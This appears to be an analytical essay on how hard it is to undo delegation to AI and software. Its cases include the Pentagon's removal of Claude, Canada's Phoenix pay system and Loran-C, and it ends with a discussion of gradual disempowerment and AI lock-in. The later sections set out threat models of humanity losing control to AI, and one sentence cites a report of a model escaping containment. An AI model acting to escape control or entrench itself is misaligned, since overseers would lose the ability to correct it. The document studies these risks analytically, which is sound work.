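| 2 April | A new memo restarts the 180-day clock | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's six months run out | 181 |
| 10 September | A senior official puts the move at about 90% complete | 195 |
| 29 September | The revised deadline | 214 |
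| 5 October | The Pentagon declares that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Reports disagree about when Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the legal basis for the ban, because they describe different steps. He announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some news reports give the date as 5 March. There were also two designations under different laws, and Anthropic did not receive the full determination under one of them until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The choice of date makes little difference to the length of the exit, which is 220 days counted from 27 February and 216 days counted from 3 March.

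The end date is less certain. The Pentagon made its statement of 5 October in answer to a question from the BBC, so the removal may have finished some days earlier. The BBC could not explain why the removal had overrun its August deadline, but the Pentagon had authorised most of the extra time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a memo in early March had allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and that an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days. A judge had suspended one of the two designations a week before the second memo, which may be why the Pentagon reissued the memo.

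### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model in Claude's place was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Most of the work lay in what people had built around Claude.

Reuters described some of this dependence in an article that Air Force Times carried in March. Maven relied on prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also needed a security certificate before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, the head of a military software contractor, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The whole removal took about seven months, so either officials hurried the approvals or his estimate applied only to the hardest cases. The process wasn't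 quick, though, and in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Some of the delay was deliberate. One Pentagon technologist told the Reuters reporters that staff were stalling because they were still using Claude to build new automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly and bet on a settlement before the deadline. That bet was reasonable at the time, because a settlement would have made months of work pointless and one seemed possible. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close". The 220 days therefore include a good deal of hesitation, and a determined principal could probably have moved faster.

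Contractors also had trouble finding out where they used Claude. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use by 1 August and remove it all by 1 September. But software companies build on each other's products, and Breaking Defense pointed out that a customer may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Franklin Turner, who doubted that most vendors could certify they had removed the company from their entire supply chain. The declaration of 5 October depends partly on such certificates, so some uses may have continued without anyone knowing.

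A few tasks went back to people. One official said that staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were in some cases doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel. He called the change wasteful but gave no figures on how much longer the work took or how many mistakes people made.

### Whether Claude was still in Maven

Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the move, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of it was complete and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude around the end of September, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven.

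These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The BBC's article says that Claude was still in use in late September and that Maven was one of the places where people had used it, but it doesn't clearly say that its sources saw Claude in Maven then. Some of the sources were former officials and contractors, and one had seen Maven in a demonstration earlier in the year. Claude could have been gone from Maven by the summer and still been in use in the remaining 10%. But Michael led the failed negotiations and wanted the move to look successful, and he didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. No independent body has published a count, so the question remains open.

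Since October, it has become less clear even whether the military has stopped using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes an interview Michael gave to CNBC on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That is narrower than the statement that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and would still allow other uses, such as finding security flaws in software.

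The legal dispute continues too. The California court ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a restricted model might fail during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

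A win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, since even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Palantir and the military's staff have now adapted their work to the replacements, so returning to Claude would mean rebuilding again.

### A new vendor for the same delegated work

The Pentagon's exit from Anthropic consisted almost entirely of switching to OpenAI's and xAI's models, and AI went on sorting the intelligence. People still approved each strike, but a commander who reads a one-page brief depends on whatever chose its contents. This is true even if Claude was, as former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described it in March, more like a chatbot than an independent agent.

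The case is therefore good evidence that the military could replace its vendor, though conditions were favourable. Claude stayed in use while the military prepared its replacement, much as the European Commission kept running British trade policy. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and it had no technical way to switch off a model it had already delivered. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, the classified networks would have had no other model, and tests of alternatives were still under way in June.

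The Pentagon barely tested whether people could have taken the work back. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days. If a trained analyst needed four hours for each target, the military would need 500 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to keep up. It could examine fewer targets, and there may be good reasons to, but that would change the standard.

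Michael concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model and should use several. That would make the next switch easier, but it wouldn't help the military do without AI. At the conference where Michael gave his figure of 90%, another official told Vincent that nobody on the official's own team may bring in a piece of work without running it through AI at least once. Some staff were therefore becoming more dependent on AI even as the military reduced its dependence on one vendor.

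It is also hard to tell whether the military had been locked in to Claude or was satisfied with it. In March, users complained that they were losing the best tool available. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Both may be right, because the models had changed in between, though Michael was not a neutral judge. Unlike the London commuters, the users couldn't go back to their old choice, so nobody knows whether they would have.

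Other parts of the government stopped using Claude much faster. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies probably had less built on Claude, and none of them was fighting a war, but their speed doesn't prove that leaving was easy. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", but only after announcing that it would disable Claude, and it would have been better to do this before the announcement.

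### How to map the dependencies

A dependency map lists every process that uses the delegate's output and what each would do if that output stopped. Contracts and invoices are a good place to start, but they show only who pays the delegate. An assessor also needs to find out who receives its output by checking computer logs, asking staff and contractors, and, where it is safe, switching the delegate off for an hour at a quiet time to see who complains.

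Each of those processes produces something that other people use, so the assessor has to keep following the output until it reaches someone who could do without it. The restaurant's buyer sends his spreadsheet to the chef, who uses it to write the menu, and the waiters load the menu into the till. The waiters have never dealt with the buyer, but if he doesn't send the spreadsheet, they can't take orders.

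For each process, the assessor should write down how long it can wait, what would happen if only this delegate failed, and what would happen if the principal had to manage with its own people. The Pentagon case shows why these answers need separate columns. "Use another model" would have been a fair answer for most of its processes, but it would have hidden the lack of any other plan.

The table is a map for an invented bank whose lending software gives every mortgage applicant a score. The bank receives 200 applications a day, and all times are in working days.

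| Process that uses the scores | How long it can wait | If this vendor's software stopped | If the bank had to manage without such software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing mortgages | 5 days | Rival software, ready in 15 days | 6 loan officers, who can decide 48 applications a day |
| Checking applications for fraud | 1 day | The same 6 loan officers | The same 6 loan officers |
| Giving brokers instant quotes online | 1 hour | Take the page down | Take the page down |
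| Choosing which late payers to call first | 7 days | Call those who owe most | Call those who owe most |
| Estimating future losses for the regulator | 20 days | Rival software, ready in 15 days | No answer |

Only one cell in the map is marked as having no answer, but the map has other problems. The rival software would arrive ten days too late for mortgage decisions. Even if the six loan officers did nothing else, they would fall behind by 152 applications a day and have a backlog of 2,280 by the time the software was ready. The bank is also counting on the same six people to check for fraud. An assessor should therefore add up the hours each group would have to work across the whole map, and treat any answer that would come too late as missing.

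The bank can take down the brokers' page if it can afford to lose the business for a few weeks. Calling the largest debtors first is a better fallback because it needs no preparation and may work nearly as well as the scores. The estimate for the regulator is easy to overlook because the bank produces it only once a month and has a good fallback if the vendor fails. But if the bank has to take lending back from software altogether, it will have 20 days to find someone who can produce that estimate by hand.

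## What fallback remains and what has been spent

Money already spent on the delegate isn't a reason to continue, though managers often cite it when they say they can't take a decision back. The money is gone whatever they do next. But it may have bought working software or trained staff, and those can make continuing cheaper than going back.

Suppose a bus company paid £900,000 for software that plans its timetables, then dismissed its planners. It will run buses for five more years. The software costs £100,000 a year to run, planners would cost £160,000 a year, and hiring and training them again would cost £150,000. Buying the software was a mistake, because over five years it costs £1.4 million and planners would have cost £800,000. But continuing now costs £500,000 and going back costs £950,000, so the company should keep the software. A manager who keeps it because "we can't throw away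 £900,000" is right by luck, and would probably give the same reason even if going back were cheaper.

The rule is to undo a delegation when the expected gain from resumption exceeds the reversal cost, ignoring past spending. Suppose the software's timetables start to lose the company £120,000 a year in fares, and *p* is the probability that this will continue. Planners would prevent the loss but cost £60,000 a year more than the software. In thousands of pounds, the company should go back if

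5 × (120*p* − 60) > 150,

which means if *p* is above 75%. The £900,000 appears nowhere in the calculation. The company could also wait until it knows more, which is a separate problem.

### Irreversible or only embarrassing

People find this rule hard to follow when they made the original decision themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. They then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

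Later evidence mostly supports Staw. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled three decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found more escalation when people were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent more. But J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found no such bias in similar experiments with marketing decisions in 1993.

These experiments measured how much people invested, so they don't show that people will call a delegation irreversible to avoid admitting a mistake. That is plausible, though, since nobody can blame a manager for continuing if there was no alternative. Evidence from real banks also supports it. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior executives had left. This doesn't prove that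 the old executives were hiding anything, because new ones may also like to blame losses on their predecessors.

An assessor should ask someone who didn't approve the delegation what reversing it would take. Anyone who says that going back is impossible should be able to name the person, machine, licence or record that is missing and say how long replacing it would take. If they can only say that going back would be awkward, the delegation is still reversible.

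### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government was short of staff and had some embarrassing problems when it launched its Phoenix pay software in 2016. Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government was also moving the payroll work of 46 of them to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, so these 46 were in effect delegating their payroll to the centre and its software. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government cut about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, the specialists who enter changes and correct errors, and created 460 at Miramichi. It expected this to provide most of a saving of $70 million a year.

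In June 2015, the executives in charge of Phoenix cancelled its only pilot because the system had serious defects and they had no time to reschedule. By July they knew that each adviser at the Miramichi centre could handle about 150 employees' files, not the 200 they had planned for. The centre could therefore handle 69,000 files in all, but it already had 92,000, and the executives later sent it another 92,000. On 11 February 2016, the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel, but the executives did not consider this advice before the launch.

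Two weeks earlier, officials had told the heads of other departments why they could not postpone. They said they lacked the money and advisers to keep the old system running, would have to ask for more funding, and might wait a long time for another chance to launch. The shortage of advisers was a real obstacle, but having to ask for money was mostly just unpleasant. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study for the government, includes accounts of other projects that had asked successfully.

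Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The government finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem, so the plan provided hardly any fallback.

The figures below come from the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The first two rows cover the 46 departments that used the Miramichi centre.

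| Measure | Early 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay requests waiting | 95,600 (January) | 494,500 (June) |
| Employees with a request waiting | 35,900 (January) | 152,500 (June) |
| Employees with an error in their pay | 30% (6 April) | 51% (19 April) |

By June 2017, underpayments and overpayments to employees totalled over $520 million. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later put the unplanned spending at about $2.2 billion, or 31 years of the promised savings. Eight years after the launch, the union PSAC said the government was still testing a possible replacement, Dayforce, and that a new system was years away.

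### When Canada could no longer go back

In September 2016, an opposition MP asked the minister responsible, Judy Foote, why the government hadn't run both pay systems for longer than February to April. She replied that officials had told her there was "no going back", because the government had moved to different systems and the advisers had left or taken other jobs (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Government Operations and Estimates*). The overlap was less useful than it sounds, because the old system was paying staff in departments that hadn't moved yet, not checking Phoenix's results.

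The old software stayed in use until the second launch, on 21 April 2016, but the 46 departments lost staff earlier. They had sent layoff notices in October 2014, and according to Goss Gilroy Inc. these took effect on 1 April 2016. That is the best single date for when those departments could no longer go back. It resulted from the decision to set the layoff date 18 months ahead, whether or not Phoenix worked.

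Postponing the launch would not have been enough, because the advisers would still have left on 1 April and the old system needed more of them than Phoenix was expected to need. If the layoffs had depended on Phoenix first paying people correctly for several months, the government could have launched in February, seen the errors and returned to the old system. Changing the layoff date in early 2016 would have breached union agreements, though the government could have sought an exception.

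After 1 April, the advisers at Miramichi could handle 69,000 of the 184,000 files from the 46 departments. Before the centralisation, each adviser had handled 184 files, and at that rate the other 115,000 would have needed 625 more people. The Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2016) shows that the temporary offices had 220 staff by September, after a summer of hiring. A new adviser can take several years to learn the work, but the government paid its employees every two weeks.

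The date could be too late. An MP said at a later hearing that only about 250 people had left in the last round, which would mean most of the expertise had already gone. The backlog of pay requests at Miramichi had also more than doubled in the year before the launch, so the government would have been returning to a service already in trouble.

It could also be too early. In July 2016, a union president told MPs that 2,700 experienced former advisers could "walk in tomorrow", according to openparliament.ca (2016). But the whole public service had only about 2,500 advisers when the project began, so his figure must have included many who had left long before. Marie Lemay, the department's top official, said at the later hearing that the department was hiring everyone it could find and that the expertise was "rarer than it used to be" (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Government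 Operations and Estimates*).

The layoffs don't explain all the errors. According to openparliament.ca, Foote said that the 55 departments that had kept their advisers were "not experiencing the same difficulty". But the 2017 audit found that the share of employees with pay errors had risen across all departments. Even with more advisers, the government would probably have had bad software, but it could have stopped using the software.

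### Loran-C and GPS

The United States gave up a fallback for GPS, its satellite navigation system, when GPS was already working well. The fallback was Loran-C, a network of ground stations whose radio signals let ships and aircraft work out their position. Most of its users had moved to GPS, and the government expected to save $190 million over five years by closing the network. The Coast Guard switched off most of the signals on 8 February 2010.

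An expert panel led by Bradford Parkinson, the chief architect of GPS, had unanimously recommended that the government finish upgrading Loran and keep it as a backup, because satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground and are easy to jam. The government disagreed, arguing that few people still used Loran and that those who needed a backup could arrange their own.

The forward-looking rule gives a rough idea of who was right. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019), Alan O'Connor and colleagues at the research institute RTI estimated that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day. Closing Loran-C saved $38 million a year. If an upgraded Loran had prevented a tenth of the damage from a 30-day outage, it would have saved $3 billion, so keeping it would have paid off if such outages happen more often than about once every 79 years.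 Nobody knows how often they will happen, and the upgrade would have cost extra. But the saving from closing Loran-C was small enough that the government needed to be very sure GPS would keep working.

The country has since come to rely on GPS even more, including for the precise time signals that telephone networks, power grids and financial markets use. Congress partly changed its mind in December 2014, when it stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling what remained of Loran. In 2018, it passed a law calling for a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress provided the money, but there was still no backup when the two years ended. In March 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, was still asking companies and the public what alternatives to develop.

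Both countries saved money by removing a fallback. Canada did so before it knew whether the new system worked, and running both systems for a few months would have revealed the problem. The United States could not have learned about a rare GPS failure from a trial, because GPS had already worked for years. The American closure also became harder to reverse over time. In 2010, the Coast Guard could have turned the transmitters back on for people who still had receivers. Today, most people who need a backup couldn't use those signals because their phones and equipment can't receive them.

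### When the work outgrows the people

A delegation can also become hard to undo because the delegate does far more work than people ever did. Even if an organisation keeps all its old staff and they stay in practice, it may still be unable to take the decisions back.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Output per developer had about doubled after ten months, and AI wrote about 90% of the changes by the end. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

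Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, setting the number of pull requests in early 2025 at 100.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A human reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
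| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, so their effort had not declined. But to comment on the same share as before, they would have had to comment on 121 changes, nearly twice as many as they did. Going back to the original number of reviewers would have made the shortage worse.

It isn't clear that the lighter review did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, although He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so the growth elsewhere may be smaller. The company could restore human review by writing less code with AI, but it would give up some of the new features and bug fixes the extra output brought.

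### The capacity ratio

An assessor can check whether the principal's remaining staff could keep up without the delegate by dividing the number of decisions the principal needs in a year by the number the staff could make. If this capacity ratio is above 1, the staff will fall further behind for as long as they have to do the work alone.

Suppose a bank used to receive 80 mortgage applications a day and had ten loan officers who could each decide eight. Lending software made applying easier, so the bank now receives 200 a day, and it has six officers left. In a year of 250 working days, it needs 50,000 decisions and its officers can make 12,000, a ratio of 4.2. Rehiring the four officers it lost would only lower the ratio to 2.5, because the workload has grown to 2.5 times what it was. The bank would need 25 officers to decide every application.

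The assessor should count the decisions the principal would still need after revocation, which may be fewer than the delegate makes now. If 60 of the 200 daily applicants are only comparing instant quotes and wouldn't wait for a human answer, the bank would need only 140 decisions a day and the ratio would fall to 2.9. Before calculating the ratio, the bank should decide whether it can accept losing those applicants, as with any lowering of the standard.

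The number of decisions staff could make should be estimated by measuring how fast they now work without the delegate. The Phoenix case shows how much the choice of figure matters. The table gives the ratio for the 184,000 files that the 460 advisers at Miramichi were to handle.

| Where the figure comes from | Files per adviser | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The government's forecast for Phoenix | 400 | 1.0 |
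| Its forecast for the centre with the old system | 200 | 2.0 |
| Advisers in departments before the move | 184 | 2.2 |
| Advisers at the centre in July 2015 | 150 | 2.7 |

The government's plan left no spare capacity even if its forecast was right. A ratio of workload to capacity only slightly below 1 isn't safe either, because work piles up between revocation and resumption and the staff need spare time to clear it. A backlog of ten days' incoming work takes 40 working days to clear at a ratio of 0.8 and 190 at 0.95.

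## When a whole society delegates to AI systems

The bank with six loan officers needs 19 more before it can take its lending back. If 100 experienced officers are looking for work, it can probably hire them within a month. But if 20 banks are in the same position, they need 380 people between them, which puts them collectively far past the capability threshold. The first five banks to hire would use up nearly the whole pool. Each bank could still honestly report that its delegation is reversible, because it is on the safe side of the threshold if the other 19 leave their delegations in place, as it assumes they will.

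An assessor therefore can't judge a society by adding up its members' answers. Even when enough people are trained, competition, small decisions that build up and the delegate's influence can keep a group in an arrangement that each member is free to leave.

### The penalty for going first

Suppose ten banks share a market and all let software decide on loans. The software answers in a minute and loan officers take a week, so a bank that goes back to loan officers loses customers. Those lost customers would cost it £3 million a year if all nine rivals kept the software, and proportionally less if some had gone back too. But its officers would save it £1 million a year by catching bad loans that the software lets through.

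| Rivals still using the software | Yearly gain from going back |
|---|---|
| 9 | −£2 million |
| 6 | −£1 million |
| 3 | £0 |
| 0 | +£1 million |

All ten banks keep the software because none wants to be among the first six to give it up, although each would be £1 million a year better off if all ten did. The banks are therefore past the cost threshold individually but not as a group.

The banks could solve this by agreeing to go back on the same date. Once all ten had done so, none would gain by breaking the agreement. Agreement is harder when most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose going back would mainly help borrowers whom the software wrongly refuses, and would cost each bank £300,000 a year even after every rival had gone back. Every bank would then want to break the agreement, so it would hold only if a regulator could punish those that did.

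Competition law can hinder either agreement, because a deal between rivals to offer a slower service looks like a cartel. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed him. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), their statements had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

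### Many small decisions

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The railway was the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, but on most days travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Each choice was sensible, but no traveller was deciding whether Ithaca should keep its railway. Together, these choices made the service unprofitable, so the company ended it.

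In a made-up example, 20,000 residents would each pay $10 a year to have a train for snowy days, so the service is worth $200,000 a year to them on those days alone. If it loses $150,000 a year, they should keep it. But the railway sells tickets for single trips, so the residents never get to make that choice.

A society's delegation to AI can build up through many separate decisions. An employer lets software screen job applicants, a school lets it mark essays, and a ministry lets it draft replies to the public. Each may check that it can reverse its own decision, but nobody decides how much of the country's judgment should pass to machines. A firm that stops training juniors counts on hiring people trained by other firms, which works until most firms do the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk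 of this kind, with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

### Influence over the decision to withdraw

To judge whether she still needs her buyer, the restaurant owner would use figures that the buyer prepares. A delegate can similarly influence whether a state takes back the power it delegated. In the eighteenth century, Britain let the East India Company govern large parts of India. In 1783, the company helped defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. Parliament created a board to supervise the company the following year, but the Crown did not take over the government of India until 1858, after a rebellion.

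Delegation to AI systems can become hard to reverse even if the systems have no ambitions of their own. The companies that supply them can spend the profits on lobbying, and officials may use AI to study whether to restrict AI. Savers also acquire a financial stake. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) lists sovereign wealth funds, university endowments and pensions among the investors now putting money into large technology companies before they go public. A government that sharply limited AI might therefore reduce the value of its citizens' pensions.

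### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three mechanisms together could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its institutions, even if no AI system rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Another reason, easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that economies and states need people's labour and thought, so they tend to collapse if they stop meeting people's basic needs. The paper calls these explicit and implicit alignment, where alignment means how far a system gives people what they want. For example, a customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages to spend.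 In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. If it replaces most labour, wages shrink, consumers have less to spend and workers lose the leverage they get from striking. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. It may not need their obedience either. In August 1991, the Soviet coup failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and automated soldiers might not refuse.

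Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people would let this happen. Firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than those that don't. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws when they hire people, but face few such burdens when they use AI. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary.

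People could try to resist by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But the firms that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting policies make the firms even richer. AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

The process could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. The usual statistics would look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, which could lead to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not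 be enough.

The most important step in this argument is the claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals had made them less democratic. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The test is only partial because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

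The end of wages would not by itself disempower people, because they could still vote and would receive the machines' income if they owned them. The disagreement is about whether they could keep their property and votes once nobody needed their work. Norway's example suggests that rights people secure beforehand can last, at least for some decades.

### How long it could last

Past tyrannies have ended because rulers died, heirs had different goals, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could remove each of these causes. People could store many copies of an exact statement of an institution's goals and compare them to correct errors. AI systems that don't age could interpret those goals, run the administration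 and staff the army. Engineers could check these systems against the stored originals to stop their values from drifting. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it against the rest, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This is a claim about what would be feasible, not a forecast, and it holds only if engineers have learned how to give AI systems lasting goals. Gradual disempowerment is different because nobody plans it. An economy of competing AI systems might keep changing forever, but people could remain powerless throughout because they would lack the money or force to regain power.

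William MacAskill argues more broadly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that several developments in the coming century could make the effects of our actions last. These include institutions that AI enforces, rulers who don't die, and the power to design the beings who come after us. He is responding to the common assumption that, short of extinction, the effects of anything we do now will fade over the centuries.

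The longer a society goes without control, the more well-being it loses. Suppose losing control lowers society's well-being by one unit a year. With a 5% chance of recovery each year, control is lost for 20 years on average. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that control is lost permanently, and that society would otherwise have had a million years ahead of it. The permanent case then contributes 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units to the expected loss, and the temporary case only about 20. The permanent case therefore accounts for 99.8% of the expected loss, even though its probability is only 1%.

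That is why some people who think lock-in is unlikely still treat it as a priority. But the result depends heavily on the million-year figure. If war or some other disaster had a 1% chance of ending society in any given year, regardless of lock-in, the permanent case would contribute 1 unit and the temporary case about 17, so the permanent share would drop to about 6%. Nobody can measure either the chance of permanent lock-in or the length of the future it would damage.

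### Objections

If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where all this delegation was leading. A good adviser would warn them well before they lost control, in time to stop. A warning alone would not be enough for the banks, because an honest adviser would correctly tell each one not to be the first to stop. But ten honest advisers might quickly negotiate an agreement to stop together and then check that everyone kept it. Much depends on whether AI makes agreement easier faster than it makes competition fiercer, which is an open question. The advice must also come while people can still act on it, from an adviser that serves its user and not the company that built it.

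Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although major technologies have met with conflict throughout history. People react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who fear losing control to AI could likewise resist long before anyone loses it.

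This is a good corrective, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons to think it would fail. They and Jedlička disagree about how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's own list of neglected social forces includes lock-in and people's attachment to AI, both of which would make withdrawal harder. The 2026 quarrel over slowing down partly supports each side. Open conflict broke out, as Jedlička would expect, but President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta rejected the call to slow down, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

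Societies have also taken back powers they delegated under competitive pressure. For centuries, states at war licensed private captains to capture enemy merchant ships and keep much of what they took. A country that gave this up alone would have weakened itself. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, seven powers gave it up together, and dozens of other states joined them. The United States had a small navy and refused to sign, but the practice still died out after the American Civil War. This precedent is encouraging, but giving up private captains may have been easier than giving up AI would be, because navies were already doing the same work and could take over at once.

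Some dependencies have never ended and have done little harm. Rich countries can't go back to life without electricity, and few people want to. But electricity doesn't decide who gets a loan or whom the police should investigate, so its example gives little reason to think that delegating those decisions would be as harmless.

Another objection is that nobody could tell when a society had passed the point of no return. The University of Oxford's work on social tipping points seems to support this. Jakob Thomä explains in the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) that such thresholds, unlike some physical limits of the climate, move as safeguards, institutions and alternatives change. OpenAI's chief scientist has written that it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable AI is, because it surpasses people in some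 respects but not others.

A threshold can exist without anyone being able to see it, as the restaurant owner found. But a theory that fits any observation is of little use, so people who believe there is a threshold should say what would count as evidence against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a starting point. It argues that extensive delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the delegate and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. An assessor can look for all three conditions. If AI took over more and more of a country's work for ten years while its courts, ministries and voters went on reversing AI decisions they disliked, that would be evidence against the theory.

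### What specialists expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk, they estimated the chance of catastrophe within five years, both if nobody took extra precautions and with "pragmatic mitigations".

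The experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, at 16.6% without extra precautions (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. Competitive dynamics was not among them, so the experts apparently think ordinary measures can reduce the risk from the race. The five included the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment, both close to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues.

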